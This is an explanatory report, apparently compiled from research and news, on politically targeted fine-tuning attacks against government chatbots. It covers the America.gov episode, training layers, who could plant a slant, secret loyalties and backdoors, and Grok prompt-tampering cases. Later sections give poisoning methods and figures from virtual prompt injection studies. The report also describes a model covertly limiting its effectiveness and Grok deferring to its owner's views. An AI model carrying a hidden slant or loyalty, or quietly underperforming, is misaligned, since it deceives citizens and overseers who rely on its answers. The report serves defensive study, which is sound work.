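# Politically targeted fine-tuning attacks on government language models

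## How a government language model is built and where its answers can be changed

A politically targeted fine-tuning attack deliberately changes how a language model handles one political subject while leaving the rest of its behaviour as it was. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, so anyone who can write or alter some of those examples can influence what the model later produces. Government models are language models that public bodies use to answer citizens or help their own staff. They are an obvious target because their answers carry official authority and many readers cannot easily check them.

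Training is one of several places where somebody can change a government model's answers, and outsiders often cannot tell where a change was made. A recent case from the United States illustrates this, although nobody has shown that it was an attack.

### The America.gov episode

President Donald Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single site for accessing federal services. Users type a question in plain language and receive an answer with links to official pages. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the site is run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and technology for much of the federal government. The White House's National Design Studio built the site on two commercial models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and its answers draw on about 29,000 government websites.

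Several of the first answers on America.gov contradicted the president. For the Associated Press, Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, recorded one answer stating that official sources show no fraud large enough to have changed the 2020 result, and another attributing recent warming largely to human emissions. While Trump was still speaking at the launch event, the site began replying to the election question that it could not answer "political questions". Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, similarly found that the site answered a question about grocery prices in the morning, refused it in the afternoon, and was answering such questions again by evening.

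The chatbot's answers were still inconsistent the next day. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that at about 9:15 a.m. Lotz asked who won the 2020 election and got a refusal, while a colleague in Arkansas was told that Biden had won. Another colleague, in Florida, found that rewording the question could change the response. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting the launch-day answers again. On 30 September, Agence France-Presse also got a refusal when it asked about election fraud, but the chatbot still rejected the claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever (*US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, 2026, carried by The Straits Times).

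The reason the answers changed is unknown. Legum blamed the administration. Agence France-Presse said it was unclear whether anyone had altered the settings. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, suggested some innocent explanations to Lotz. A politically charged factual question may be so close to what the model treats as too political that chance decides each reply. Gemini and Grok may also handle the question differently, and the site stores some answers for reuse for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could explain the change, but said the guardrails (the instructions and filters that restrict what a system will answer) could also be "shaping the output to be ideologically aligned" with the president or his party. The GSA did not immediately answer questions about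 the guardrails, and the White House said only that the site would keep receiving updates.

Stored answers could explain why two people saw different things at the same hour, but not what produced the first refusal. Chance could explain scattered refusals, but it fits less well with refusals that began for the Associated Press during the launch event and reached Legum the same afternoon. Still, the evidence is only a handful of single questions and screenshots, too few to distinguish an unlucky run from a changed instruction. Only people with access to the configuration and its history could determine the cause.

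### From a question to an answer

Suppose a parliament is debating a bill to cap annual rent increases at 3 per cent, and a tenant asks the housing ministry's chatbot what the cap would do.

Most of what shapes the reply happened long before the tenant typed anything. In **pretraining**, a supplier trains a network on a very large body of text. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce the loss

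$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the weights and x_t for the token that actually came next. The formula rewards a good prediction of the text, whatever the text's merits. If most of the writing about rent caps in the training data dwells on housing shortages, sentences about shortages become the likelier continuation. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, makes the general point that a model trained mostly on polarised sources will give polarised answers, and adds that buyers can seldom check. The published documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, lists only broad categories of training data, such as public internet text and material from third parties.

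After pretraining, a network can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. **Instruction tuning** corrects this by training it on examples that pair a request with a good response. The loss is usually the same as in pretraining, except that the supplier counts only the tokens of the response. The model learns from these examples how to present an answer, including how long to make it, whether to open with a conclusion, and how to treat a request for an opinion. It also learns what a summary of a disputed bill normally looks like, which is the habit relevant to the tenant's question.

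**Preference training** works on comparisons. Human raters, or another model standing in for them, see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In a common version of the method, the supplier fits a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y), so that the probability of a rater choosing answer A over answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The supplier then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour. Political judgement enters through the raters and their written guidelines. If the guidelines favour answers that open with the government's stated aim, the reward model will tend to score such answers higher, and the ministry's chatbot will be more likely to begin an answer about the rent bill with the government's stated aim.

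These stages produce the base model, the general model that a supplier has trained before anyone adapts it to a particular use. An agency may then carry out **fine-tuning of its own**, perhaps on a few thousand past enquiries with replies that its staff have approved. It can let this training change all the weights, or it can freeze them and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that sits alongside the originals. In the widely used method called low-rank adaptation, the adapted version of a weight matrix W is

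$$W' = W + BA$$

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights, a B with 8 columns and an A with 8 rows hold 65,536 weights between them, which is 0.4 per cent as many. The result is a small file that an operator can attach, replace or remove without touching the base model. Many government systems skip this stage and rely on the two layers that follow.

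The **system prompt** is a set of instructions that the operator places ahead of every user's question. It might tell the ministry's chatbot to keep answers under 200 words, cite official pages and decline questions about political parties. It involves no training, and users normally cannot see it. America.gov replied that it could not share internal instructions when Axios asked about its system prompt. Separate filters may inspect the question or the answer and return a refusal instead.

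The last layer is **retrieval**. Software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. For the tenant's question, it might find the ministry's page on the bill, a press release and two paragraphs of an impact assessment. Retrieval keeps answers current, but it also means that an edit to a web page can change an answer without any change to the model. For instance, the America.gov answer on climate cited federal climate-science pages, and it would probably change to match if an agency rewrote them. Users can supply documents too. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) notes that America.gov accepts uploaded PDF files.

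Different people control these layers, and the later ones change much faster. The intervals below are typical ones, and individual services depart from them.

| Layer | Who controls it | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The supplier | With a new generation of model, often many months apart |
| Instruction tuning | The supplier, often with outside firms that write examples | With most releases, including minor ones |
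| Preference training | The supplier, through its raters and guidelines | With most releases |
| Agency fine-tuning or adapter | The agency, or a contractor working for it | Every few weeks or months, if at all |
| System prompt and filters | The operator of the service; the supplier may add its own | At any time, within minutes |
| Retrieved documents | The editors of the source pages, and whoever runs the search index | Continuously |

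Some answers on America.gov disappeared in the afternoon and returned by evening, which suggests a cause in the lower half of the table. Nobody retrains a large model and reverses the work in an afternoon, although an operator could switch a finished adapter on and off that quickly.

The layers also differ in what an investigator can read afterwards. A system prompt is ordinary text, and a well-run website keeps a history of its edits. An adapter or a fine-tuned model is a file of numbers, so an investigator can't read through it to find an instruction to soften criticism of the rent bill. An inspection that would catch a bias planted in the system prompt can therefore miss the same bias in the weights.

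Agencies depend heavily on the supplier for the upper half. In August 2025, the GSA announced an agreement under which Google offered federal agencies its "Gemini for Government" package for $0.47 per agency through 2026 (GSA, 2025). At that price, few agencies have a reason to train a model themselves, and a change that the supplier makes to a shared model can reach many of them at once. Hickok reports that the government said it had no guardrails beyond the suppliers' own for the models on USAi, a federal platform that gives agencies access to several suppliers. US rules on neutral AI now call for some documentation from suppliers, but Hickok points out that they do not explicitly require suppliers to disclose the datasets and tools they take from third parties.

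### Answers for the public and answers for officials

America.gov answers the public, so anyone can test it, and dozens of people did so within hours. A model that helps officials is harder to observe. In January 2025 the British government announced a package of AI tools for civil servants, called Humphrey. One of them, Consult, sorts the public's replies to policy consultations into themes. Suppose the housing ministry used a tool of this kind for a consultation on the rent cap. A minister might read a two-page summary of 30,000 replies. The order of the themes, and whether two complaints were counted as one theme or two, would affect what the minister believed the public thought.

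Internal government systems can have very large numbers of users. Hickok puts the number of military and civilian personnel with access to GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's platform, at more than 3 million. Their questions and answers stay behind a login, so fewer outsiders could expose a political tilt than in a public service. A summary may also reach a decision-maker under an official's name, with nothing to mark which sentences came from a model. However, officials can often check an answer because they know the subject and have the source documents, while a tenant asking a public service about rent usually cannot.

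### Framing without falsehood

Return to the tenant, and suppose that the ministry's impact assessment contains two estimates. The cap would save the average covered household €40 a month, and over ten years it would reduce the number of new rental homes by 5 per cent. Tenants' unions stress the saving and landlords' associations stress the lost homes. The chatbot might answer:

> The bill would protect about 500,000 households from rent rises above 3 per cent a year. The ministry estimates that the average household would save €40 a month. Landlords' associations argue that fewer new homes would be built.

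Or it might answer:

> The bill would restrict what landlords can charge. The ministry estimates that it would reduce the number of new rental homes by 5 per cent over ten years. Tenants' unions argue that people who already have a lease would pay less.

Every sentence in both answers is accurate, but each answer supports one effect with a figure and the ministry's authority and presents the other as an interest group's opinion, with no figure. The verbs also differ: one bill "protects" and the other "restricts". This is framing, the choice of emphasis, wording, order and omitted facts that favours one side without needing a false statement. A model has a slant when its answers measurably tend to favour the same side.

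Every answer involves some framing, because something has to come first. In the Associated Press's transcript from America.gov, for example, the answer on the 2020 election began with the absence of outcome-changing fraud and then added that "isolated election crimes did occur and have been prosecuted". The answer would have been just as true in the reverse order, but it would have left a hasty reader with a different impression.

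Framing is harder to catch than a false statement. If the chatbot had told the tenant that the cap was 5 per cent, anyone with the bill could have shown that the answer was wrong. A framed answer passes the same check because each sentence is accurate, and links to official sources do not help because each sentence has a genuine source. To detect the framing, a reader has to notice what the answer leaves out or plays down, which requires already knowing that material. Even a well-informed reader who objects will have to argue about what a fair summary would have been, and tenants' unions and landlords will not agree on that.

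Randomness makes such a change harder to detect. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so even an even-handed model will sometimes lead with the saving and sometimes with the lost homes. Suppose it leads with the saving 50 per cent of the time before an update, meaning any change to a model in service, and 65 per cent of the time afterwards. No single answer would look odd. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a tester would need about 170 answers from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The tenant sees only one answer and never learns what the neighbours were told. People noticed the change on America.gov within hours because refusals are easy to tell from answers and reporters were comparing screenshots. A change in which fact came first would have been much harder to spot that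 way.

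## Who could tilt a government model, and through which point of entry

At least seven kinds of people or organisations can reach one or more layers of a government model. The table describes what each could do in principle. For most, there is no public record of anyone having done it. The traces listed in the last column survive only where somebody keeps the records.

| Who | Access needed | What they could change | How narrow the change could be | Trace |
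|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who publishes text or datasets | None inside the supplier or agency | Pretraining data, public fine-tuning datasets, pages that retrieval finds | One topic, but with little control over the result | The published text, often with a date and an account name |
| Data-labelling firm | A contract to write or compare answers | Instruction-tuning examples and preference ratings | One topic, if the firm handles enough tasks on it | Ratings and examples linked to individual workers |
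| Fine-tuning contractor | The agency's training examples and the training job | An adapter, or all the weights of the agency's copy | One topic or one wording, in one agency | The training set and job logs, which the contractor may hold |
| Employee of the supplier | Credentials for the data, weights or prompts | Any layer that the supplier controls | One topic or one wording | Access logs and review records |
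| Supplier's leadership | Power to give orders or waive a review | Any layer that the supplier controls, including the raters' guidelines | Anything from a general tilt to one topic | Messages and approvals that may look like ordinary work |
| State that has penetrated or can compel a supplier | Stolen credentials, a recruited employee or a legal order | The same layers as the supplier's staff | One topic or one wording | Signs of intrusion, or an order that the supplier may not disclose |
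| Public body's political leadership | Authority over the service | System prompt, filters, source documents, choice of contractor | A single question | Edit histories, emails and contracts |

### From the open web to the minister's office

An outsider needs the least access and has the least control. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), call the poisoning of public pretraining data a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker cannot tell whether the text will survive the supplier's filters and enter a training run, or how it would affect the model. It can still work. They cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 planted a way around the safety guardrails of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, by placing text in public code repositories. That attack was not political, and unlocking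 a model is a cruder aim than changing its emphasis on rent caps. Banerjee and Aarne add that outsiders may also reach the later stages of training, where a supplier uses its users' ratings of answers to train the model.

A labelling firm shapes the model's answers more directly, because its staff write the example answers for instruction tuning and compare pairs of answers for preference training. When several raters judge each pair, a single biased rater will usually be outvoted. The firm's managers are better placed to tilt the model because they interpret the supplier's guidelines for all the raters. If they told every rater that a good answer about housing should begin with supply, the model's answers about rent could tilt even if all the raters worked honestly.

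Of the possible attackers, the fine-tuning contractor can target a single agency most precisely. Suppose the housing ministry hires a firm to turn 5,000 old enquiries into training examples. The firm decides how the replies about rent read, trains the adapter and hands it over as a file of numbers. If an attacker had written or altered some examples to change the model's later behaviour, these poisoned examples would still be in the training set, but the ministry could look for them only if its contract entitled it to a copy of the set. Banerjee and Aarne think, without having measured it, that suppliers probably vet data for these later stages of training less strictly than text from the web, because suppliers expect attacks to come from outside.

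An employee of the supplier may be able to tilt a government model without poisoning it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from a research non-profit, points out that someone with enough access could swap a widely used model for a copy with different weights or a different prompt. The official model and its training data would still pass an inspection, because the public would be using the altered copy. The note's author suspects that leading AI companies do not yet reliably prevent this.

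Banerjee and Aarne single out executives among the insiders because they can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the review of their own conduct. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts company leaders and states at the top of its list of likely attackers for similar reasons. The essay is about attackers using much more capable models to seize power, but tilting a model's answers about a rent bill would require no more access.

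A US appeals court has accepted that a government department can reasonably fear interference by the supplier of its model. In September 2026, it voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's labelling of the AI company Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which followed a dispute over military uses of the company's Claude models. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The judges did not, in that passage, accuse Anthropic of having done so. A federal judge in California had earlier ruled against the Pentagon over a parallel designation. The feared manipulation would also stop the model from doing its job, which an agency would notice sooner than a change of emphasis.

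States can break in, recruit an employee or give orders to a supplier on their own territory. Banerjee and Aarne consider them the most likely attackers because of their budgets and their history of sabotaging sensitive technology. The risk of diplomatic damage if they are exposed restrains them, but that risk is lower for a state that legally compels a domestic company than for one that breaks into a foreign company.

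Banerjee and Aarne list states, insiders, terrorist organisations and AI systems that pursue their own goals among the possible attackers. They omit the customer's political leadership, although they want independent oversight to guard against "domestic capture". This is a serious gap for a government model, because ministers and their appointees don't need a stolen password to tilt it. They can tell an official to edit the system prompt, or have someone rewrite the web pages that retrieval searches, and staff may carry out either request as routine work.

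A model might also have goals of its own. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum mostly by staff of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the US government should therefore treat the models it uses as insider risks. By its definition, an insider has authorised access and takes actions that can damage national security, deliberately or not. Most existing rules refer to a person, so they may not cover models. The memorandum recommends testing each model under the conditions in which it is actually used and monitoring it continuously.

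The paper covers models that leak, sabotage or blackmail because their training went wrong, and it does not discuss a slant that somebody planted. Such a slant in an intelligence briefing could fit the paper's definition, but the proposed monitoring might miss it, because a model that writes a lopsided summary of documents it is allowed to read takes no forbidden action.

### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

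Banerjee and Aarne use "subversion" for attacks that make a model serve the attacker, and distinguish cases by sophistication. A model with **systematic ideological bias** generally favours one side, such as the Chinese Communist Party. A **basic backdoor** is a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a phrase or a sign that the model is working on government software. A model with a **sophisticated secret loyalty** works for the attacker across many situations without needing a specific trigger, and hides that it is doing so.

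They consider ideological bias the least worrying because it shows up everywhere, so an evaluator can find it by repeatedly asking the model about politically sensitive subjects. They think the main thing missing is an institution with the staff and mandate to do this. They also concede that finding such a bias does not remove it, and that any official verdict on bias will become a political dispute because people disagree about what "neutral" means.

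A slant on one policy does not fit neatly into this scheme. It needs no secret phrase, but the topic acts as the trigger, and a test on other topics will find nothing. The arithmetic shows how quickly it disappears from a general test. Suppose that a share *q* of the test questions touches the affected topic and that the slant moves those answers by *d* percentage points. The average over the whole test then moves by only *qd*, and the number of answers needed to detect the movement grows roughly in proportion to

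$$\frac{1}{(qd)^2}$$

When every question was about the rent bill, detecting a 15-point shift took about 170 answers from each version. If only one question in a hundred is about the rent bill (*q* = 0.01), the average moves by 0.15 points, and a tester who looks only at the average would need about 1.7 million answers from each version. Reporting results by topic avoids this problem, but only if the test includes the rent bill. If the trigger is a phrase that no tester tries, *q* is zero and more answers don't help.

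The fullest account of secret loyalties is a position paper by Kwon and colleagues (2026), *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. A secretly loyal model advances the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without this being disclosed to its operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive of the company that made the model. Forethought's summary of the paper, in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, describes two scales on which these loyalties vary. The first is how broadly the loyalty activates, from responding to a trigger the attacker chose to relying on the model's own continuous reading of the situation. The second is how much freedom the model has to act, from taking a fixed action to doing whatever it judges useful.

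A housing chatbot at the narrow end of both scales might leave out the estimated saving whenever a question mentions the rent bill. At the broad end, it would favour the governing party wherever it could in any conversation, perhaps by praising a benefit scheme to one user and playing down a delay to another. The attacker chooses the exact behaviour in advance in the narrow case but only a goal in the broad one, where the model's responses then vary with the conversation and there may be no recurring sentence or trigger for an auditor to find.

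Secret loyalties range from narrow ones, where a model favours a principal only under specific conditions, to broad ones, where it schemes on someone else's behalf. Tilting a ministry's answers on one bill requires only the narrow kind, and Kwon and colleagues point to working examples in models with downloadable weights. These include the models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). Tests of inputs and outputs mostly failed to detect the loyalties in those models. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that current models lacked the intelligence and awareness of their situation to scheme for someone else, but that claim applies to the broad kind.

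*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that defenders have an advantage because every secret loyalty has a beneficiary and few beneficiaries are plausible. The essay counts about 25 high-priority beneficiaries, mainly senior officials of certain states and the heads of AI companies, or between 500 and 2,000 people if technical insiders are included. An auditor could test a model for favouritism towards each of them. This works less well for domestic policy. A slant against a rent cap would benefit landlords and the parties that oppose the cap, but the model's answers might not mention any of them, so the test could miss it.

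### What happened with Grok

The documented cases closest to this threat involve Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. They happened on its commercial service in 2025, more than a year before America.gov launched with Grok as one of its two models.

In February 2025, users who read Grok's published system prompt noticed a new instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. The xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone for confirmation, and that the company had reversed it once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

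The system prompt was also involved in May, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in public replies to users of Musk's social network X. xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt early on 14 May, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). An Associated Press story carried by Arab News (2025) adds that xAI blamed an employee whose change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts.

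This case most closely matches the threat because an insider made the change and aimed it at one political subject. The change was also clumsy, since users could see that the chatbot kept bringing up South Africa. The claim that both changes were unauthorised comes from xAI itself.

In July, just after Grok 4 was released, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering a disputed question. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt. Willison asked for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". The behaviour was inconsistent. Another user's Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", the model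 ran several searches and returned a long comparison of both sides.

Willison obtained the system prompt from Grok and found no instruction to consult Musk. Willison thought the best explanation was that the model "knew" that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so treated Musk's views as a guide when asked for its own. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. It added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

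On that account, the behaviour came from what the model had learned in training, and the search tool only fetched the posts. So the weights were involved, but there is no evidence that anyone had trained Grok to defer to its owner. Kwon and colleagues are evidently referring to this case when they cite a deployed model that was found to "systematically consult a specific individual's views" before answering some political questions. Willison's mixed results support a weaker claim than "systematically", and if xAI's explanation is correct, the loyalty was accidental.

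The New York Times tested how xAI's deliberate prompt changes in the same period affected Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers.

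The test shows that a few sentences in a prompt can shift political answers without any training. Instructions to be "politically incorrect" and to distrust the mainstream media shifted answers on many subjects at once, some in the opposite direction from the one Musk seemed to want. None of these incidents is a proven fine-tuning attack.

### No confirmed case in a government system

News coverage up to early December 2026 appears to contain no confirmed case of anyone poisoning a government model for political ends. This is only limited reassurance, because most of the traces in the table are in logs and contracts that outsiders cannot read, and a skilful change of framing might never prompt anyone to look.

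Reporters have found attempts to influence commercial chatbots. CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (2026) describes a network of fake local news sites across 14 US states, which researchers believe were designed to make chatbots favour certain candidates. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated claims from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate from Texas. The video appeared on 20 October 2026 and the article on 2 November, so the claims probably reached the tools through live search rather than training. A government service that searches the open web could have the same weakness, though one that retrieves only official pages would be harder to influence this way.

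### When a partisan change is an attack

The Straits Times noted that America.gov's retreat from questions about the 2020 election led to speculation about interference by the administration. If the speculation were correct, the people responsible for the service would have changed it themselves, which is hard to call an attack in the same sense as a contractor's hidden edit.

A reasonable test is whether the person who made the change had the authority to make it, and whether those who rely on the model or have to check it could find out. A contractor who secretly tilts the rent answers fails both parts. A minister who announces that the chatbot will present the government's case for the bill passes both, however partisan the result, and voters and parliament can respond. Kwon and colleagues mainly emphasize disclosure. They argue that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may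 be able to deal with an open loyalty, such as one written into the supplier's published specification for the model, but not with a secret one. By that standard, a minister's secret instruction counts as an attack even if the minister had the right to set the chatbot's policy.

The test is hard to apply, partly because authority over a service does not cover every use of it. In many countries ministers may use public money to explain a policy but not to campaign for their party, and a few words in a system prompt could cross that line. A supplier's executives have authority over their product in general, but an agency that bought a neutral assistant has not agreed to one that promotes their politics. The organisation that decides whether a change was authorised may also be the one the change embarrasses, as with xAI in February and May 2025.

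Disclosure raises the question of who has to be told. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it disclosed in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) that the model would limit its effectiveness on certain requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). The limits weren't political, and anyone could have read about them in the system card, but the people they affected still felt deceived. A tenant is even less likely to read a ministry's technical documentation than a developer is to read a system card.

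Published instructions can also be incomplete. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed several lines in its system prompt, and Willison found that one of them was missing from the company's published prompt history. Even a complete prompt doesn't show how its instructions change the model's answers. Grok's instruction to distrust the media was public, but its effect became clear only after a 41-question test. Fine-tuning leaves no instruction to publish, so the operator would have to disclose the training examples and the guidelines behind them.

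A model can become slanted without anyone intending it. If xAI's explanation is right, nobody decided that Grok should consult Musk's views, so there was no decision to authorise or disclose. A ministry that found the same behaviour in its housing chatbot would have no attacker to look for, but it would still have to correct the answers.

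## How poisoned fine-tuning changes answers on one political topic

A very small number of training examples can give a model a slant on one subject. In the founding demonstration, *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) made a small chatbot markedly more negative about Joe Biden by poisoning 26 of its roughly 52,000 training examples. Even with 520 poisoned examples, its answers to general requests stayed about as good as before.

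In virtual prompt injection, a model learns in training to answer questions on a chosen topic as if its input included an extra instruction, although nobody has added one. In ordinary prompt injection, an attacker does add the instruction to the input, for example by hiding it in a web page that the model retrieves.

The idea had two forerunners. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, trained summarisation models to put a favourable "spin" on any article containing a chosen word. The share of positive summaries rose from 41.2 to 65.3 per cent, while standard accuracy scores fell only slightly. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, showed that about 100 poisoned examples could make a model mishandle any text containing a chosen phrase, even in tasks the attacker had not poisoned. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mainly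 altered the training process. The attacker in Yan and colleagues' study, like the one in Wan and colleagues', only contributes data, but makes the model give plausible slanted answers instead of errors.

### The definition

Yan and colleagues define the behaviour that the attacker wants as

$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p, & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{response to } x, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

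M is the poisoned model and x is a user's request. The trigger scenario X_t is the set of all requests on the attacker's chosen topic. The virtual prompt p is the hidden instruction, and ⊕ means joining two pieces of text.

For the housing ministry's chatbot, X_t might be all questions about the rent bill, and p might be an instruction to stress the lost homes. When a tenant asks what the rent cap would do, the poisoned chatbot answers as an unpoisoned one would if the tenant had also asked it to stress the lost homes. It still answers questions outside X_t, such as how to report a broken boiler, in the usual way.

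To produce this behaviour, the attacker pairs ordinary questions on the topic with answers that follow the hidden instruction, but leaves the instruction itself out of the training examples. Instruction tuning raises the probability of each answer given its question, so the model learns to associate the topic with the slant. The clean examples teach it to answer everything else normally. Anyone inspecting a poisoned example would find a sensible question and a fluent, somewhat one-sided answer, with no code word or instruction to be biased.

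The definition describes a perfect attack. In practice, a model has to learn both the hidden instruction and the limits of the topic from examples, so it follows the instruction only some of the time.

### What the experiment found

Yan and colleagues attacked Alpaca 7B, an early open chatbot with about 7 billion weights. Its developers built it by training Meta's Llama model on about 52,000 pairs of instructions and responses. In the main experiments, Yan and colleagues replaced 520 of these pairs (1 per cent) with poisoned examples on a single topic, either Joe Biden, the AI company OpenAI, or abortion.

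They then asked each model 200 new open-ended questions on that topic, after filtering out any that closely resembled the training questions. ChatGPT rated each answer's sentiment towards the topic from −5 to +5, and any score below zero counted as negative. GPT-4 separately rated each answer's quality from 1 to 10.

| Topic | Negative answers before | Negative answers after | Quality before | Quality after |
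|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| OpenAI | 6% | 72% | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| Abortion | 10% | 32% | 7.4 | 6.4 |

Far fewer poisoned examples also worked. With 26 examples, 26 per cent of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 52, 40 per cent were. The test had only 200 questions, so the difference between 40 per cent and the 44.5 per cent reached with 520 examples could easily be chance, and 52 examples may have been nearly as effective as 520.

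The overall poisoning rate understates how much of the training data about Biden was poisoned. Alpaca's original training data contained only seven instructions that mentioned Biden, so the 26 poisoned examples made up about four fifths of the fine-tuning examples about him. A ministry's training set would probably contain many honest answers about rent, which would dilute an attack by an outsider but not one by a contractor who writes all the rent answers.

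Adding 520 honest examples about Biden barely changed the results, so extra training on the topic was not enough by itself to make the answers more negative. Openly adding the negative instruction to every question raised the unpoisoned model's negative answers about Biden to only 11 per cent, a quarter of the rate after poisoning. Yan and colleagues also tested a rival method, AutoPoison, which attaches slanted answers to randomly chosen questions. It produced negative answers about Biden only 10.5 per cent of the time, which suggests that the poisoned questions have to be about the target topic.

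The slant spread little beyond the targeted topic. For each target, Yan and colleagues tested nine contrast topics with 200 questions each. After the attack targeting Biden, the share of negative answers rose from 0 to 1.5 per cent for Kamala Harris and from 35.5 to 36 per cent for Donald Trump. After the attack targeting abortion, the share rose from 7.3 to 10.2 per cent for euthanasia and fell slightly for capital punishment. The largest side effect came from the attack targeting OpenAI, which raised the share of negative answers about DeepMind, another AI company, from 6.2 to 11.5 per cent. Other fine-tuning experiments have produced slants that spread much further.

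The slant lowered answer quality on the target topic by roughly one point for every 22 to 25 percentage points of added negativity. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to the one-sided content rather than to damage from the training. Answers about Biden from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the stronger model that wrote the poisoned answers, dropped by a similar amount when the researchers explicitly told it to be negative. Defenders can look for this drop, and filtering the training data by quality removed most of the poisoned examples in most settings. But quality on general requests stayed between 5.0 and 5.2, compared with 5.1 before the attack, so a general test would not have revealed the problem.

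A favourable slant reduced answer quality less than a hostile one. When Yan and colleagues steered the model in favour of abortion, positive answers rose from 35.5 to 73 per cent and quality fell by only 0.7 points. At least 82 per cent of Alpaca's answers about Biden and about OpenAI were already positive, so those figures had less room to rise. The smaller loss of quality matters for a government model because a governing party would often want its bill praised rather than attacked.

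### Why abortion moved least

Fine-tuning in the negative direction shifted the model's answers on abortion by 22 points, compared with 44.5 for Biden and 66 for OpenAI. Yan and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. People have long argued about abortion, so the pretraining data included a great deal about it, whereas OpenAI was a fairly new subject. A few hundred examples would more easily override associations learned from less text. If so, it would be easier to shift a model's answers about a new bill than about an old controversy.

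Yan and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and some of their other results fit it poorly. Answers on abortion moved 37.5 points in the positive direction, which is hard to explain if pretraining had fixed how the model treats the subject. The poisoned training answers may also have been mild. When explicitly told to be negative about abortion, text-davinci-003 gave negative answers only 34 per cent of the time. The poisoned Alpaca reached 32 per cent, so it may have learned nearly all the negativity in its training examples.

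A later replication also suggests that the wording of the poisoned answers matters. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on Llama-2-7b-chat, which its developer had already trained as a chatbot. They assumed the attacker was the model's builder, and poisoned between 5 and 100 per cent of the fine-tuning data. Another model, GPT-5-nano, scored the answers' negativity from 0 to 1.

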